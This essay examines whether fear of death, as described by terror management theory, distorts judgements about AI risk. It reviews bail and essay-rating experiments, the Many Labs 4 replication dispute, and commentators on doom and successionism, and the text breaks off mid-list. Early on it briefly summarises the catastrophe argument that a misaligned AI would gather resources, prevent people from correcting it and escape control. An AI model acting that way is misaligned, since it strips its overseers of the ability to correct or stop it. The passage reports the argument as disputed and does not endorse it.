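# Do thoughts of death and extinction distort reasoning about AI risk?

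## What is terror management theory, and why apply it to AI risk?

Terror management theory is a social psychology theory about how people live with the knowledge that they will die. Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed it in 1986. They argued that people control their fear of death by keeping faith in a cultural worldview, a shared picture of what the world is like and how to live in it, and by believing that they matter within it. If so, reminders of death should make people cling harder to both beliefs. Psychologists have tested this prediction in hundreds of experiments, many of which ask people to write about their own death and then judge someone else.

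Some claims about artificial intelligence are also reminders of death. On 8 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, saying that AI laboratories were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger agreed with Coxon and said Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that this estimate covered a ten-year period and that Hubinger considered current risks low.

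A reader who sees that figure has to judge whether the evidence for it is good, and also has to think, at least briefly, about dying along with their family and everyone who might have remembered them. Terror management theory gives a reason to suspect that this thought affects the reader's judgment of the evidence.

### The argument, and the people who explain it away

The usual argument for AI catastrophe is that companies may build AI systems that are better than people at most kinds of reasoning and planning, but nobody has a dependable way to give such a system exactly the goals its makers want. A system with somewhat different goals would have reason to gather resources and to prevent people from correcting it, because both help with almost any goal. If it were capable enough, it would succeed, and people would die or permanently lose control of their future. Many versions of the argument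 assume AI of at least human level, as *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) points out. Some add that there would be no second attempt. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023), for example, relays the claim that the first system to escape control and begin improving itself would end humanity and the natural biosphere. Critics dispute every step of the argument.

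Campaigners have used the fear of death to explain why people dismiss AI risk. PauseAI, a group that wants to pause development of the most powerful AI systems, includes denial of one's own death in a long list of obstacles in *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, alongside fear of ridicule and the habit of assuming that life will go on as normal. The group also quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, on why he came to the subject late: "I think that I didn't want to think too much about it". But Bengio's explanation was mainly about ego and the difficulty of accepting that decades of one's own work might be dangerous, which is not obviously a fear of dying. A terror management theorist could still claim it as support, since the theory counts a life's work as a protection against the fear of death. That the theory can fit such examples so easily is a reason to be cautious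 about it.

Other writers instead offer psychological explanations for alarm about AI. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, an essay for people who worry about AI, links the alarm to inner distress and says that every generation has had its own fear of the world ending. The standfirst of Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) says that tales of AI systems with a will to survive "say more about us than they do about language models". People who want AI built faster also talk about death. *What AI Has To Do With Death* cites the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who has argued that slowing AI down is essentially murder because advanced AI could prevent deaths from car crashes and pandemics.

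Solomon has been more careful than most people who borrow such ideas. In *How fear of death creates extremists* (Benson, 2026), he considered whether the theory explains "doomerism", the general belief that humanity is headed for a terrible future, and said this was not entirely clear. He thought some of it might be a rational response to what people see around them, while the more extreme versions might have to do with thoughts of mortality. The question was not about AI in particular.

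### From Becker to a testable theory

The idea comes from Ernest Becker, an American cultural anthropologist whose book *The Denial of Death* appeared in 1973. Becker traced behaviour and culture to a fear of death that people suppress so well they barely notice it, rather than to childhood sexuality, as Sigmund Freud had. He saw much of culture as an attempt to get round death. In his view, people have children, make art and join causes partly so that something of them will last, and they turn on outsiders and dissenters partly because control over others feels like control over death. Becker died of cancer at 49, less than a year after publication, and the book won a posthumous Pulitzer Prize.

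The New Republic's *The One Percent's Fear of Death Is Wreaking Havoc on the World*, though sympathetic to Becker, observes that he cited no studies or surveys and argued almost entirely from Freud, Otto Rank and a few other theorists. Greenberg, Pyszczynski and Solomon had met as graduate students at the University of Kansas in the late 1970s and thought Becker had explained much of what they were studying. Journals repeatedly rejected their work. One editor told them that the ideas "won't be taken seriously unless you can provide evidence for them", so they began turning Becker's claims into predictions that an experiment could contradict.

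The theory starts from the idea that people share other animals' drive to stay alive, but only people can think about the future in the abstract and so know that death is certain and may come at any time. The theory holds that worldviews make this knowledge bearable by offering a kind of immortality. It may be literal, as with heaven or reincarnation, or symbolic, the sense of living on through something that outlasts oneself. The Ernest Becker Foundation's page *Terror Management Theory* gives belonging to a great nation, amassing a fortune and having children as examples of the symbolic kind. Self-esteem matters because worldviews offer immortality only to people who live up to them. According to Simply Psychology's *Terror Management Theory*, Greenberg and colleagues' stated aim when they set out the theory in 1986 was to explain what self-esteem is for.

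Most of the experiments test a weak point in this arrangement. People can't check a worldview directly against the facts, so they rely on others agreeing with them. When someone disagrees, or breaks the rules and seems to suffer no consequences, that suggests the worldview might be wrong. If the worldview keeps the fear of death down, such a challenge is a threat even when it has nothing to do with dying.

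Three hypotheses follow, and researchers test them in different ways.

- **The anxiety-buffer hypothesis.** If self-esteem protects against the fear of death, then raising it should make people less anxious when something threatens them. In two early studies the founders and their colleagues raised some participants' self-esteem and then threatened them with electric shocks. Those participants showed smaller changes in skin conductance, a bodily sign of stress, than participants whose self-esteem the researchers had left alone. In another study, they reported less anxiety after watching gory footage of death.
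- **The mortality salience hypothesis.** Mortality salience is the state of having been reminded of one's own death. If worldviews protect against that fear, a reminder should increase the need for them, and people should become warmer towards those who share their beliefs and harsher towards those who challenge them. Psychologists call this worldview defence. In one early study, Christian participants who had thought about death rated a fellow Christian more favourably and a Jewish person less favourably.
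- **The death-thought accessibility hypothesis.** This reverses the order. If a worldview keeps thoughts of death away, an attack on it should let them back in. Researchers measure how readily such thoughts come to mind with word fragments such as COFF\_\_, which a participant can complete as "coffee" or "coffin".

Of the three, the mortality salience hypothesis matters most for AI risk because it concerns how thinking about death affects people's judgement. Experimenters have reminded people of death in many ways, from interviewing them in front of a funeral parlour to showing them the word "death" for about 30 milliseconds, too briefly for them to notice it.

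The theory's founders later distinguished two kinds of defence by when people use them. While thoughts of death are conscious, people use *proximal* defences, which deal with death directly, such as changing the subject or telling themselves that they are healthy and that the danger is decades away. Once the thoughts have left awareness but can still come to mind easily, people use *distal* defences, which bolster their worldview or self-esteem but have no logical connection with staying alive. On this account, someone who has just read that AI may kill them should first look for reasons why it will not. Any hardening of their politics or religion should come later, when they are thinking about something else. For this reason experimenters usually put a delay or an unrelated task between the reminder of death and the judgement they want to measure.

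### The judges who set bail

The first of six experiments in *Evidence For Terror Management Theory* (Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues, 1989) became the model for the field. The participants were 22 municipal court judges, 15 men and 7 women, in a large city in the American Southwest. They had volunteered for what they believed was a study of personality, attitudes and bail decisions. Each completed a packet of forms and dropped it in a collection box.

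Half of the packets contained an extra sheet. It was presented as a new kind of personality test and asked the judge to write about what would happen to them as they physically died, and about the emotions that the thought of their own death aroused. The other judges got nothing in its place. Retellings often get this wrong. Simply Psychology, for example, has the control group reflecting on a neutral topic. Every judge then filled in a checklist of current moods and read the same case file, which was nearly identical in form to the ones they saw at work. It described a woman charged with prostitution who had one earlier conviction, no record of missing court dates and few verified ties to the community. The judges had to set her bail.

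The judges who had written about death set it at $455 on average, compared with $50 for the others. The two groups did not differ reliably on the mood checklist, which counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that thinking about death had just put the judges in a bad mood.

Rosenblatt and colleagues chose prostitution because it made the charge a moral one. They argued that the defendant had broken a rule that belonged to the judges' worldview, and that the reminder of death made the judges more ready to defend that worldview. Their second experiment tested this explanation with students, after measuring how much each of them disapproved of prostitution. The death questions raised bail from about $78 to $414 among those who disapproved most, but only from $118 to $146 among those who disapproved least. The questions did not lower the students' ratings of the experimenter, who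 had broken no rule. A general negativity towards other people would also not explain the third experiment, in which students recommended a reward for a woman who had risked her safety to report a violent mugger, and the death questions raised the average from $1,112 to $3,476.

The remaining experiments tested other explanations. A mirror on the desk, which makes people more self-conscious, did not raise bail the way the death questions did. Pulse and skin measurements gave no sign that physical arousal was responsible. The judges' experiment also had a flaw, because only the group that answered the death questions had done any extra writing. One of the later studies fixed this by having some control participants answer parallel questions about eating.

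| Experiment | Participants analysed | Control condition | Average bail, death reminder | Average bail, control | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 judges | No extra sheet | $455 | $50 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 51 students | No extra sheet | $283 | $132 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 32 students | No extra sheet | $438 | $134 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 83 students | No extra sheet | $538 | $102 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 36 students | Questions about eating, or no extra sheet | $474 | $220 (eating), $290 (no sheet) | 1.0 |
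| 6 | 34 students | Questionnaire on general anxiety | $400 | $100 | 1.3 |

The last column gives an effect size, a measure of how strong an effect is that allows comparison between studies with different scales. A $405 gap in bail would be small if judges normally differed by thousands of dollars on such a charge, but huge if most agreed to within $20. The statistic d therefore divides the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group. When scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.9 means the average person in one group scores higher than roughly four-fifths of the other group. With a d of 0.1, that share is 54%, close to the 50% expected if there were no effect.

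Rosenblatt and colleagues did not report d, but it follows from their test statistic, F(1, 20) = 4.70, if the two groups of judges were of equal size:

d ≈ 2 × √(F / N) = 2 × √(4.70 / 22) ≈ 0.92

The other common measure is the correlation r, which runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one) when the effect goes in the predicted direction:

r = √(F / (F + 20)) = √(4.70 / 24.70) ≈ 0.44

By the usual conventions of social psychology this is a large effect, but 22 people are too few to estimate its size precisely. A 95% confidence interval around that d runs from just above zero to about 1.8, so the data fit a trivial influence on judges almost as well as a very large one. A few very high bail amounts among the eleven or so judges who wrote about death also probably account for a good part of the result. A gap of $405 and a d of 0.92 imply a standard deviation of around $440. Because bail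 cannot fall below zero, a control group that averaged $50 could not have varied nearly that much, so most of the spread must have come from the judges who wrote about death.

All six student experiments came out the same way, which makes a fluke less likely. But their effects are strikingly big for such a slight intervention, and a large multi-laboratory attempt to replicate another classic mortality salience result found essentially no effect.

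### What a claim of distortion needs

Even if the result about judges is sound, setting bail is very different from weighing a forecast about AI. The idea that fear of death distorts people's thinking about AI risk depends on four separate claims, and it fails if any one of them is false. The claims need different kinds of evidence and are discussed in turn below.

1. **Reminders of death change people's judgements.** This is the only one of the four that the bail experiments address. Even here the claim has to specify which judgements change and by how much, because an effect with a d of 0.1 could be perfectly real and still explain almost nothing about why people disagree over AI.

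2. **Arguments about AI catastrophe act as reminders of death.** The judges wrote about their own bodies dying. A forecast about humanity is more abstract, and a reader may take it in as a remark about technology or politics without once picturing their own end. It might also work more strongly than an ordinary reminder. Most of what gives people symbolic immortality, such as descendants, a nation or a body of work, would vanish in the same event, so the usual consolations would go too.

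3. **The change reaches judgements about AI.** Bail for a prostitute touches on a moral rule that many of the participants held already, and the second experiment found hardly any effect among those who did not hold it. Plenty of people have no settled view of AI to defend. For those who do, the direction of the change should depend on what the view is: faith in technological progress and distrust of technology companies are both worldviews, and a reminder of death could strengthen either.

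4. **The change moves people away from the evidence.** In the judges' experiment the death questions contained no information about the defendant, so whatever difference they made was a distortion, and it did not matter that nobody could say whether $50 or $455 was the right figure. An argument about AI catastrophe is harder to deal with, because the sentences that bring death to mind are the same ones that present the evidence. A reader who finishes it more worried than before may be frightened, or may have found the reasoning convincing. Fright could even improve the judgement of someone who had been too complacent to look at the reasoning in the first place.

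## Would the theory predict too much alarm about AI or too little?

Terror management theory could predict either. It holds that people who think about death will protect whatever eases their fear of it, which differs from person to person. An engineer who trusts technology to keep improving life and an activist who expects it to end in disaster might read the same warning about AI, think about dying just as vividly, and disagree more than they did before.

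At least four predictions about AI follow from the theory. Writers have proposed some version of each, usually to explain why other people are wrong.

### Denial while death is on the reader's mind

The theory's simplest prediction concerns proximal defences, the attempts to push away a conscious thought of death. These should lead anyone who connects the argument about AI with their own death to play the danger down, whatever their politics or religion. In an experiment, estimates of the risk should fall straight after a reminder of death, then recover once a few minutes of an unrelated task have pushed the thought out of mind.

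PauseAI attributes both disbelief in AI risk and accusations against AI safety to denial. Some critics call AI safety a cult, or a conspiracy by technology companies to make their products sound powerful. PauseAI thinks these explanations appeal to people mainly because they are comforting. It also disputes them directly, saying that people who warn about AI have no single leader, rituals or dogma, and that many are scientists with nothing to gain.

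But PauseAI says on the same page that a superintelligent AI does not trigger any of our instinctive fears, and that fear often comes only after a long time spent thinking about it. If so, it is hard to see what a newcomer who laughs at the idea is defending against. A terror management theorist can reply that the defence works before the person notices any fear, but that makes denial very hard to tell apart from lack of interest. PauseAI also lists two reasons for doubting AI risk that don't depend on fear: every past prediction of the end of the world has failed, and new technology has mostly been good for people.

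David Wood, who thinks that AI more capable than people is a serious prospect, makes a fuller case in Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity*. He extends Becker's idea from the person to the species, arguing that people also fear that humanity will die out or be surpassed by a superior intelligence. This fear makes them receptive to any argument that seems to rule out those outcomes. His examples are claims that AI is overhyped, that it is a technology like any other, that humanity has already come through upheavals such as writing and the steam engine, and that someone could always cut the power. Wood considers all these arguments flawed, but he accepts that the case for taking AI seriously has to stand up rationally too.

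Wood expects the most hostility from critics who cannot see any credible way for AI to leave humanity better off. If he is right, a believable account of a good outcome should make people less dismissive of the danger, which an experiment could check. In his own account, AI lifts human minds to "higher levels of transcendence, vitality, and consciousness". To a terror management theorist, that looks a lot like an offer of immortality. It might well calm people down, but by giving them a new defence against the fear of death to replace dismissing the danger.

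### Faith in progress

Other people might resist warnings about AI to protect their worldview. Suppose someone is confident in the future because they believe science and technology steadily make life better. That belief can partly serve the purpose of belief in an afterlife, since it lets a person feel part of something that will continue and improve after they die. A warning that the most advanced technology could kill everyone directly contradicts it. If the theory is right, a reminder of death should make such a person harsher towards the warning and whoever gave it. The effect should appear after a delay, because worldview defence is distal, and it should be weak or absent in people who never had much faith in progress.

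Bastiaan Rutjens and two colleagues at the University of Amsterdam tested the first part of this reasoning in *Things will get better* (2009). They ran three experiments, which between them covered most of what the theory says about a worldview:

- Participants who had been thinking about death disagreed more with an essay arguing that human progress is an illusion.
- Reading that essay made death-related thoughts come to mind more easily.
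- When the psychologists first strengthened participants' belief in progress, a reminder of death had less effect on those thoughts, and participants reacted less defensively to an essay that threatened their worldview.

This is the most direct support for the idea that faith in progress guards against the fear of death. But the essay denied progress in general, while many people who warn about AI think highly of progress and make an exception for one technology. It is unclear whether believers in progress would treat such a warning as an attack on their worldview.

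Believers in progress may also dislike warnings about AI for a simpler reason. Optimism about technology has usually proved right for a few centuries, and people who have learned to rely on that pattern will doubt anyone who predicts disaster. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. If people are only following a rule of thumb, writing about their own death beforehand should not change how they judge the warning.

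The evidence that reminders of death strengthen faith in science is weaker than the evidence for faith in progress. In a 2013 experiment with 60 participants, Farias and colleagues found that non-religious people expressed more belief in science as the best way to understand the world after a reminder of death. Zarzeczna and Preston (2025), in *Meaning in Science as a Response to Existential Threat*, adapted that experiment for a much larger sample of non-religious people in Britain and the United States. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Roughly half of the participants wrote about their own death and the rest about dental pain. Everyone then rated their mood, which provided the delay, and said how far science gave them a sense of meaning, awe and connection, which the researchers call spirituality of science.

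The researchers excluded 98 people who had guessed the purpose of the study and three who failed an attention check, leaving 697 participants. The two groups hardly differed (d = 0.07, 95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.22). They calculated that the data were about seven times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one.

This does not directly contradict the 2013 result, because the outcome measured was different. Zarzeczna and Preston note that belief in science may be a better defence than spirituality, since people share it with a group, while spirituality is more private. But they also cite a 2019 study in which affirming a belief in science failed to protect scientists against acute stress. That is some evidence against the idea that AI researchers use their faith in science to defend themselves against thoughts of death.

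The written answers may matter more than the main result. Only 35% of the people who wrote about their own death described anxiety about it, while 29% said they were not afraid. Another 19% were sad or worried, for example about leaving loved ones behind or goals unmet. In the other group, which wrote about dental pain, 56% described anxiety. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the theory's defenders can say that the fear that matters is unconscious. But the answers are still a problem for anyone who explains secular people's views on AI by their terror of death, because most of the secular people in this study didn't report any terror.

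### Worldviews that expect a catastrophe

A worldview can also include the end of the world. *Introduction—A Common Structure* describes a plot that recurs across cultures and periods, in which the end is coming, evil people are to blame, and those who act may be saved. Such a story can make life more bearable despite its content, because it explains what is happening and gives believers a part to play, possibly a heroic one.

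Reassurance is a threat to people who get their friends, their work and their sense of mattering from the belief that AI is about to end the world. A reminder of death should therefore raise their estimate of the danger and make them harsher towards experts who say that things will probably be fine. This prediction covers only people with that kind of stake in the belief. A statistician who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% after reading the arguments may have nothing to defend.

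The best evidence that death reminders can work this way comes from a study of belief in apocalyptic prophecy (Routledge, Abeyta and Roylance, 2018). After a reminder of death, participants high in religious fundamentalism believed more strongly in the apocalypse, while those low in fundamentalism believed in it less. The theory should predict this split, which is hard to explain if thoughts of death make everyone gloomy. But forecasts about AI do not come from scripture, and many of their readers would reject any prophecy. If those readers behave like the less fundamentalist participants, reminders of death would make them less worried about AI.

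The LessWrong writer Valentine has done the most to argue that fear drives the alarm about AI. He had spent about a decade trying to save the world by the time he co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality in 2012, and he later decided that he had been using fear of the world's end "like an addictive drug". In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, he relays his father's explanation that most people know they will die but cannot face it, so the suppressed fear affects how they see the world and leads them to treat plausible concerns as threats to everyone's existence.

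Unlike worldview defence, the projection Valentine's father describes needs no prior belief in catastrophe, so it could affect people who first heard of AI risk last week. Valentine himself has come to doubt that it is all about mortality. The mechanism he describes at most length is distress from infancy, before a child has words for it, which adults then express by telling each other how terrible things are. If that is the cause, terror management theory does not apply.

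He proposed that if January 2028 came and the situation felt much as it had in mid-2025, with disaster still seeming imminent, people should pause and consider whether their feelings were producing the sense of doom. The LessWrong user habryka objected that the date was too early. Most people he knew who expected transformative AI fairly soon thought it would most likely arrive between 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would be little evidence against their view. Another reader pointed out that a delay is evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, but very little evidence about how dangerous it will be.

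Valentine replied that he was instead asking what people would observe if distress, rather than the facts, were behind the talk of doom. One of his answers was that predicted dates should keep slipping, though he thought this a slow and noisy signal. It is also weak evidence, because forecasters can be too early for many reasons. An author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, told him that his own estimate had moved about a year later during the previous year, and that it was "really nice, psychologically" to see timelines lengthen. Someone defending a belief in imminent catastrophe should find such news unwelcome. One remark can't settle the question, but enough similar reactions could count against the theory.

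Readers of an earlier and more forceful post by Valentine on the same theme disagreed about whether it described them. Some said it described exactly what they had gone through. One reader traced his youthful dread of nuclear war and environmental collapse to not wanting to die. Others said they felt nothing of the kind and still expected AI to wipe out humanity. Another objection was that the same argument could be made against any cause people care about. Valentine partly concedes, accepting that someone who is sure of their view of AI has good reason to ignore his explanation as a distraction that is hard to falsify.

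### AI as a way to live on

The theory also suggests that some people will be drawn to AI because of what it might do about death. The appeal could be literal, if they expect advanced AI to cure ageing or preserve their minds, or symbolic, if they think of AI systems as descendants who will carry something of humanity forward. A reminder of death should make these people keener on AI and less patient with proposals to slow it down. The literal appeal should matter most to those who don't expect a religious afterlife.

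An experiment with 360 atheists gives this some support. Psychologists led some of them to think about an afterlife and others about medicine that could extend life indefinitely. They then reminded some participants of death and gave everyone a chance to defend a secular worldview. The reminder made participants defend it more if they had thought about an afterlife, but not if they had thought about medicine. This suggests that the prospect of science postponing death could comfort atheists as heaven comforts believers. The experiment didn't involve AI, but some enthusiasts want AI to postpone death.

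Symbolic immortality is easiest to see in AI successionism, the view that it would be good, heroic or at least inevitable for AI to replace humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec stated the idea plainly when he called future machines our "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form". On Vox's podcast The Gray Area, the journalist Sigal Samuel discussed how successionism borrows from old religious ideas of salvation and transcendence.

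Jan Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that successionist ideas spread, whether or not they are true, because AI progress is painful to think about and people welcome a story that removes the pain. Dread of human extinction is only one of the sources of pain he lists. People who build AI also want to think of themselves as good. Many are sad at the thought that machines will outdo them, want to be on the winning side, or have always assumed that progress is good. So although his account resembles terror management theory, it would still hold if fear of death played no part.

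Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied to *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that one could write much the same post about AI safety. He also thought it bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments. Kulveit said he had somewhat overlapping concerns about belief in doom and had notes for a post on them. Another commenter wondered whether a very high estimate of the chance of doom might be comforting, since more bad news hardly hurts when things already look hopeless, and it is a relief to think that one's own failures won't decide the outcome.

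Another reply was that Kulveit had assumed other people feel as he does. On this view, most successionists expect technology to turn out well, so they never seriously consider the downsides and have no fear to resolve. This seems to me the most damaging objection to coping explanations in general, since it also applies to people who dismiss AI risk. Anyone offering such an explanation first has to show that the fear exists.

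One defender of a related position said that he did not work in AI and had none of the motives Kulveit described. He argued that humanity may well destroy itself by some other means, in which case building powerful AI would at least leave something intelligent in the solar system. A terror management theorist would readily interpret this as a wish for symbolic immortality, and it may be one. But the argument also has premises that a reader can examine, and the theory fits it so easily that we learn little from the fit.

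### Which beliefs people defend

The four predictions all depend on what a person already believes, and some experiments have compared believers with non-believers. Lifshin, Jeff Greenberg (one of the theory's founders) and colleagues studied a case close to that of AI in *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* (2016). They ran five studies of how people react to an article predicting the end of humanity. They reasoned that such an article undermines hope of symbolic immortality, because nobody would be left to remember anyone, but not belief in an immortal soul.

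In the first two studies, people who firmly believed in a soul resisted the article less than people who did not. The second study, with 81 participants, also included an unrelated scientific article, which both groups accepted about equally, so believers were not just more willing to agree with whatever they read. However, the researchers could not assign people a belief in the soul. Many believers belong to religions that teach that the world will end, so they may have resisted the article less because they already half expected what it said.

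The later studies avoid this problem by changing what soul believers were thinking about. In the third (80 participants), soul believers who first answered questions about symbolic immortality became more resistant to the article. In the fourth (144 participants), soul believers agreed with the article less after answering these questions than after a reminder of death or a task about dental pain, as Levesque (2016) reported for the psychology news site PsyPost. The last study (74 participants) set the end of the world 50 to 200 years in the future, so that participants' families would be safe from it, and the result was similar.

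For AI, this suggests that secular people who hope to live on through their work or reputation should be the most resistant to a forecast of extinction. Wood thinks some critics reject the idea of superhuman AI because they want the human mind to have a soul that outlives the body, but Lifshin and colleagues found that belief in a soul made people more willing to accept humanity's end. Both could be right, because a machine that matches the human mind threatens the idea of a soul and the end of the world does not. A believer might accept that humanity will perish but deny that a computer could think. A survey with questions only about "AI risk" would not separate beliefs about extinction from beliefs about whether machines can think.

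Norenzayan and colleagues found a similar divide in Canada. After a reminder of death, only the non-religious participants defended their worldview, as if religious belief had already dealt with the threat for the others. *Testing the causal relationship between religious belief and death anxiety* reports more mixed results. Both believers and non-believers reported more anxiety about death when something threatened their own worldview. On an indirect measure, though, religious belief reduced anxiety in both groups, including people who said they had no such belief.

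Other results fit the theory less well. According to In-Mind's *Death and deities*, one study found that reminders of death made non-believers even less religious, while two others found no effect on them. In one of those two, by Norenzayan and Hansen, Christians who had been reminded of death believed more strongly in Buddha and in shamanic spirits. The theory would have predicted weaker belief, as a defence of their Christian worldview. Perhaps the reminder instead made them want supernatural help from any source.

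### What a fair test would need

Suppose that a psychologist reminds people of death and then asks them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Let a share q of the participants believe in progress and lower their estimates by a percentage points, while the rest expect disaster and raise theirs by b points. Then

average change = (1 − q) × b − q × a

Suppose half the group believes in progress and half has a catastrophic worldview. If thinking about death lowers the first half's estimates of AI risk by 5 points and raises the second half's by 5, the average does not change, and the psychologist will conclude that thinking about death has no effect. If 60% believe in progress, the average falls by just one point. This also makes the theory easy to defend after a disappointing result, because its supporters can say that anyone whose estimate rose had a catastrophic worldview and anyone whose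 estimate fell believed in progress.

To get a clear prediction from the theory, researchers can measure each person's worldview before reminding them of death and write down which way their estimate of AI risk should move. Lifshin and colleagues asked their first participants about religion weeks in advance. Zarzeczna and Preston measured belief in science at the start of the session, because thinking about death might have changed the answers. An experiment on AI would need separate questions about progress, expected catastrophe, an afterlife and hopes of living on through technology. Researchers would also have to specify in advance which belief should have the stronger effect when a person's beliefs conflict, as those of a religious engineer who worries about AI might. Because the theory predicts denial immediately after the reminder and worldview defence only later, they would need to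 ask some people for their estimates straight away and others after a delay.

One reader of Valentine's essay suggested the simpler approach of giving people a standard mood questionnaire to see whether those who worry about AI feel worse than others. The result would be useful, but it could not show whether the low mood or the worry came first. A person who has correctly concluded that they are in danger will probably feel bad about it. Terror management theory is equally compatible with alarm about AI and dismissal of it, so it explains neither until someone measures people's worldviews beforehand and predicts how each person will react.

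## Do the classic experiments replicate?

All of these predictions about AI depend on reminders of death changing people's judgements. Hundreds of published psychology experiments appeared to show this effect. But when several teams repeated some of the best-known experiments with far more participants, they found little or no effect.

### Rating two essay writers

The largest of these tests repeated an experiment from a 1994 article by Greenberg, Pyszczynski, Solomon and two colleagues. In the original, participants in the United States wrote about either their own death or watching television. They then gave their opinion of two essay writers, one who praised the country and one who criticised it. The theory treats national pride as part of many people's worldview, so participants who had thought about death should have favoured the patriotic writer more strongly, and Greenberg and colleagues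 reported that they did.

Howard, Alvarez and colleagues ran a version with 98 students at Ithaca College, described in *When American college students contemplate their eventual death, how pro-US are they?* One group answered much the same questions about death as the judges in the bail experiment, and the others answered similar questions about television. The pro-American essay emphasised freedom and safety, and the anti-American one emphasised income inequality and the self-centredness of Americans. Students rated how likeable, intelligent and knowledgeable each writer seemed.

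Researchers turn these ratings into a single score for worldview defence. As Klein explains in *ML4 Supplemental Results in rMarkdown*, they average a participant's ratings of each writer and subtract one average from the other:

worldview defence = average rating of the pro-American writer − average rating of the anti-American writer

Suppose a student gives the pro-American writer 7, 6 and 8 out of 9, and the anti-American writer 4, 5 and 3. The averages are 7 and 4, so the student's score is the difference, 3. If the theory is right, people who have just written about death should score higher than people who have written about television.

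The worldview defence score rises if people rate the writer who praises their country higher or the one who criticises it lower, but it stays the same if both ratings rise equally. At Ithaca, students who had written about death rated both writers somewhat higher, and worldview defence was almost identical in the two groups. The students also liked the anti-American writer better than the pro-American one. This is a problem for the experiment because criticism of the United States doesn't threaten people who agree with it.

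### Twenty-one laboratories

Howard and colleagues were taking part in Many Labs 4, in which 21 American laboratories repeated the 1994 experiment. The project's organisers wanted to know whether advice from the original researchers helps a replication succeed, since defenders of an original result often say that a failed replication shows the new team lacked the necessary skill. They did not set out to test terror management theory itself. Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019) say in *Many Labs 4* that they wanted a finding with strong support that might still depend on practical know-how. They also needed experts willing to share that know-how, and some terror management researchers were.

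The organisers randomly assigned about half of the laboratories to work "in house". These teams knew which study to repeat but could not consult an expert, so they designed their own versions from the published description. The other, "author-advised" laboratories all followed one procedure, which the organisers had developed in long exchanges with several of the original authors. Where possible, two teams at the same university each ran a different version.

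Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Many Labs 4*, the preprint that first reported the results, gave a total of 2,220 participants and found no effect under any conditions. The published article, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Many Labs 4*, kept 1,550 participants from 17 laboratories after exclusions. The pooled effect was g = 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. (Hedges' g is almost the same as d, with a small correction for small samples.)

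An effect of 0.07 would mean that the average person who had written about death showed more worldview defence than 53% of those who had written about television. Even at the top of the interval, that share would be 57%. The interval is narrow enough that a true effect of 0.2, which psychologists usually call small, would have had a better than 95% chance of being detected.

Expert advice made no detectable difference, and the author-advised laboratories did not find the effect either. Results varied between laboratories no more than expected by chance. Klein also analysed the two writers' ratings separately, in case subtracting one from the other had hidden an effect, and found none on either. The higher ratings for both writers at Ithaca were therefore probably a fluke.

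The organisers could not learn whether expert help makes an effect easier to find, because nobody had found it. They wrote in the published article that the 1994 result was either a false positive or depended on conditions that "are not fully understood or no longer exist". Klein and colleagues thought that the field now needed a convincing demonstration of the basic effect, with the predictions and analysis specified in advance.

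### The argument over which data to include

Two months after the preprint appeared, Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski objected that the project had not followed its own preregistered plan. Researchers preregister a study by posting their hypotheses, sample size and intended analysis before they see the results. Otherwise they can try several analyses and report whichever one supports their hypothesis, sometimes without realising it.

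The objection concerned the size of each laboratory's sample. The plan set a target of 80 participants per laboratory, 40 in each group. Chatard and colleagues treated this as a minimum and dropped the laboratories that fell short. In their main analyses, they also left out every in-house laboratory. They found a significant effect in the direction the theory predicts.

In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues checked the plan. Under it, samples would count if they had "at least 60 participants by the time data collection ends", and having fewer than 80 was not a reason for exclusion. The preprint had applied no minimum, so the critics were right that Klein and colleagues had departed from the plan, but wrong about what it required.

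Klein and colleagues applied the 60-person rule in the published article, which reduced the number of laboratories from 21 to 17. They also removed 566 people, about a quarter of the data, whom some in-house laboratories had tested before the organisers posted the plan on 15 February 2017. Hoogeveen and colleagues thought this was a waste, because the organisers had not looked at any results when they wrote the plan. The organisers still departed from the plan in one way. They used a simpler statistical model because the planned one often failed to produce a stable answer. According to *ml4*, Many Labs 4's public collection of data and code, this made no important difference to the results. After all these changes, the effect was still close to zero.

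The demand for bigger samples reflects a reasonable worry that small studies have low statistical power, meaning that they have little chance of detecting a real effect. But a laboratory with 80 participants also has low power, and would detect a true effect of d = 0.2 only about one time in seven. Many Labs 4 got its power from combining laboratories, so removing the smaller ones makes a real effect harder to detect.

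### Forty-five ways to choose the data

Julia Haaf, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, described what followed the preprint as a "heated debate". She, Hoogeveen and three colleagues tried to settle it with a multiverse analysis, in which they analysed the data in every way either side had proposed and in some ways of their own.

There were five choices to make:

- **Which participants to include.** The original authors had suggested that the effect might appear only in white participants born in the United States, or only in those who also felt strongly American (at least 7 on a nine-point scale). The alternative was to keep everyone with complete answers.
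- **How large a laboratory had to be.** The options were no minimum, 60 people or 80.
- **Whether to include the in-house laboratories.**
- **Whether to include people tested before the plan was public.**
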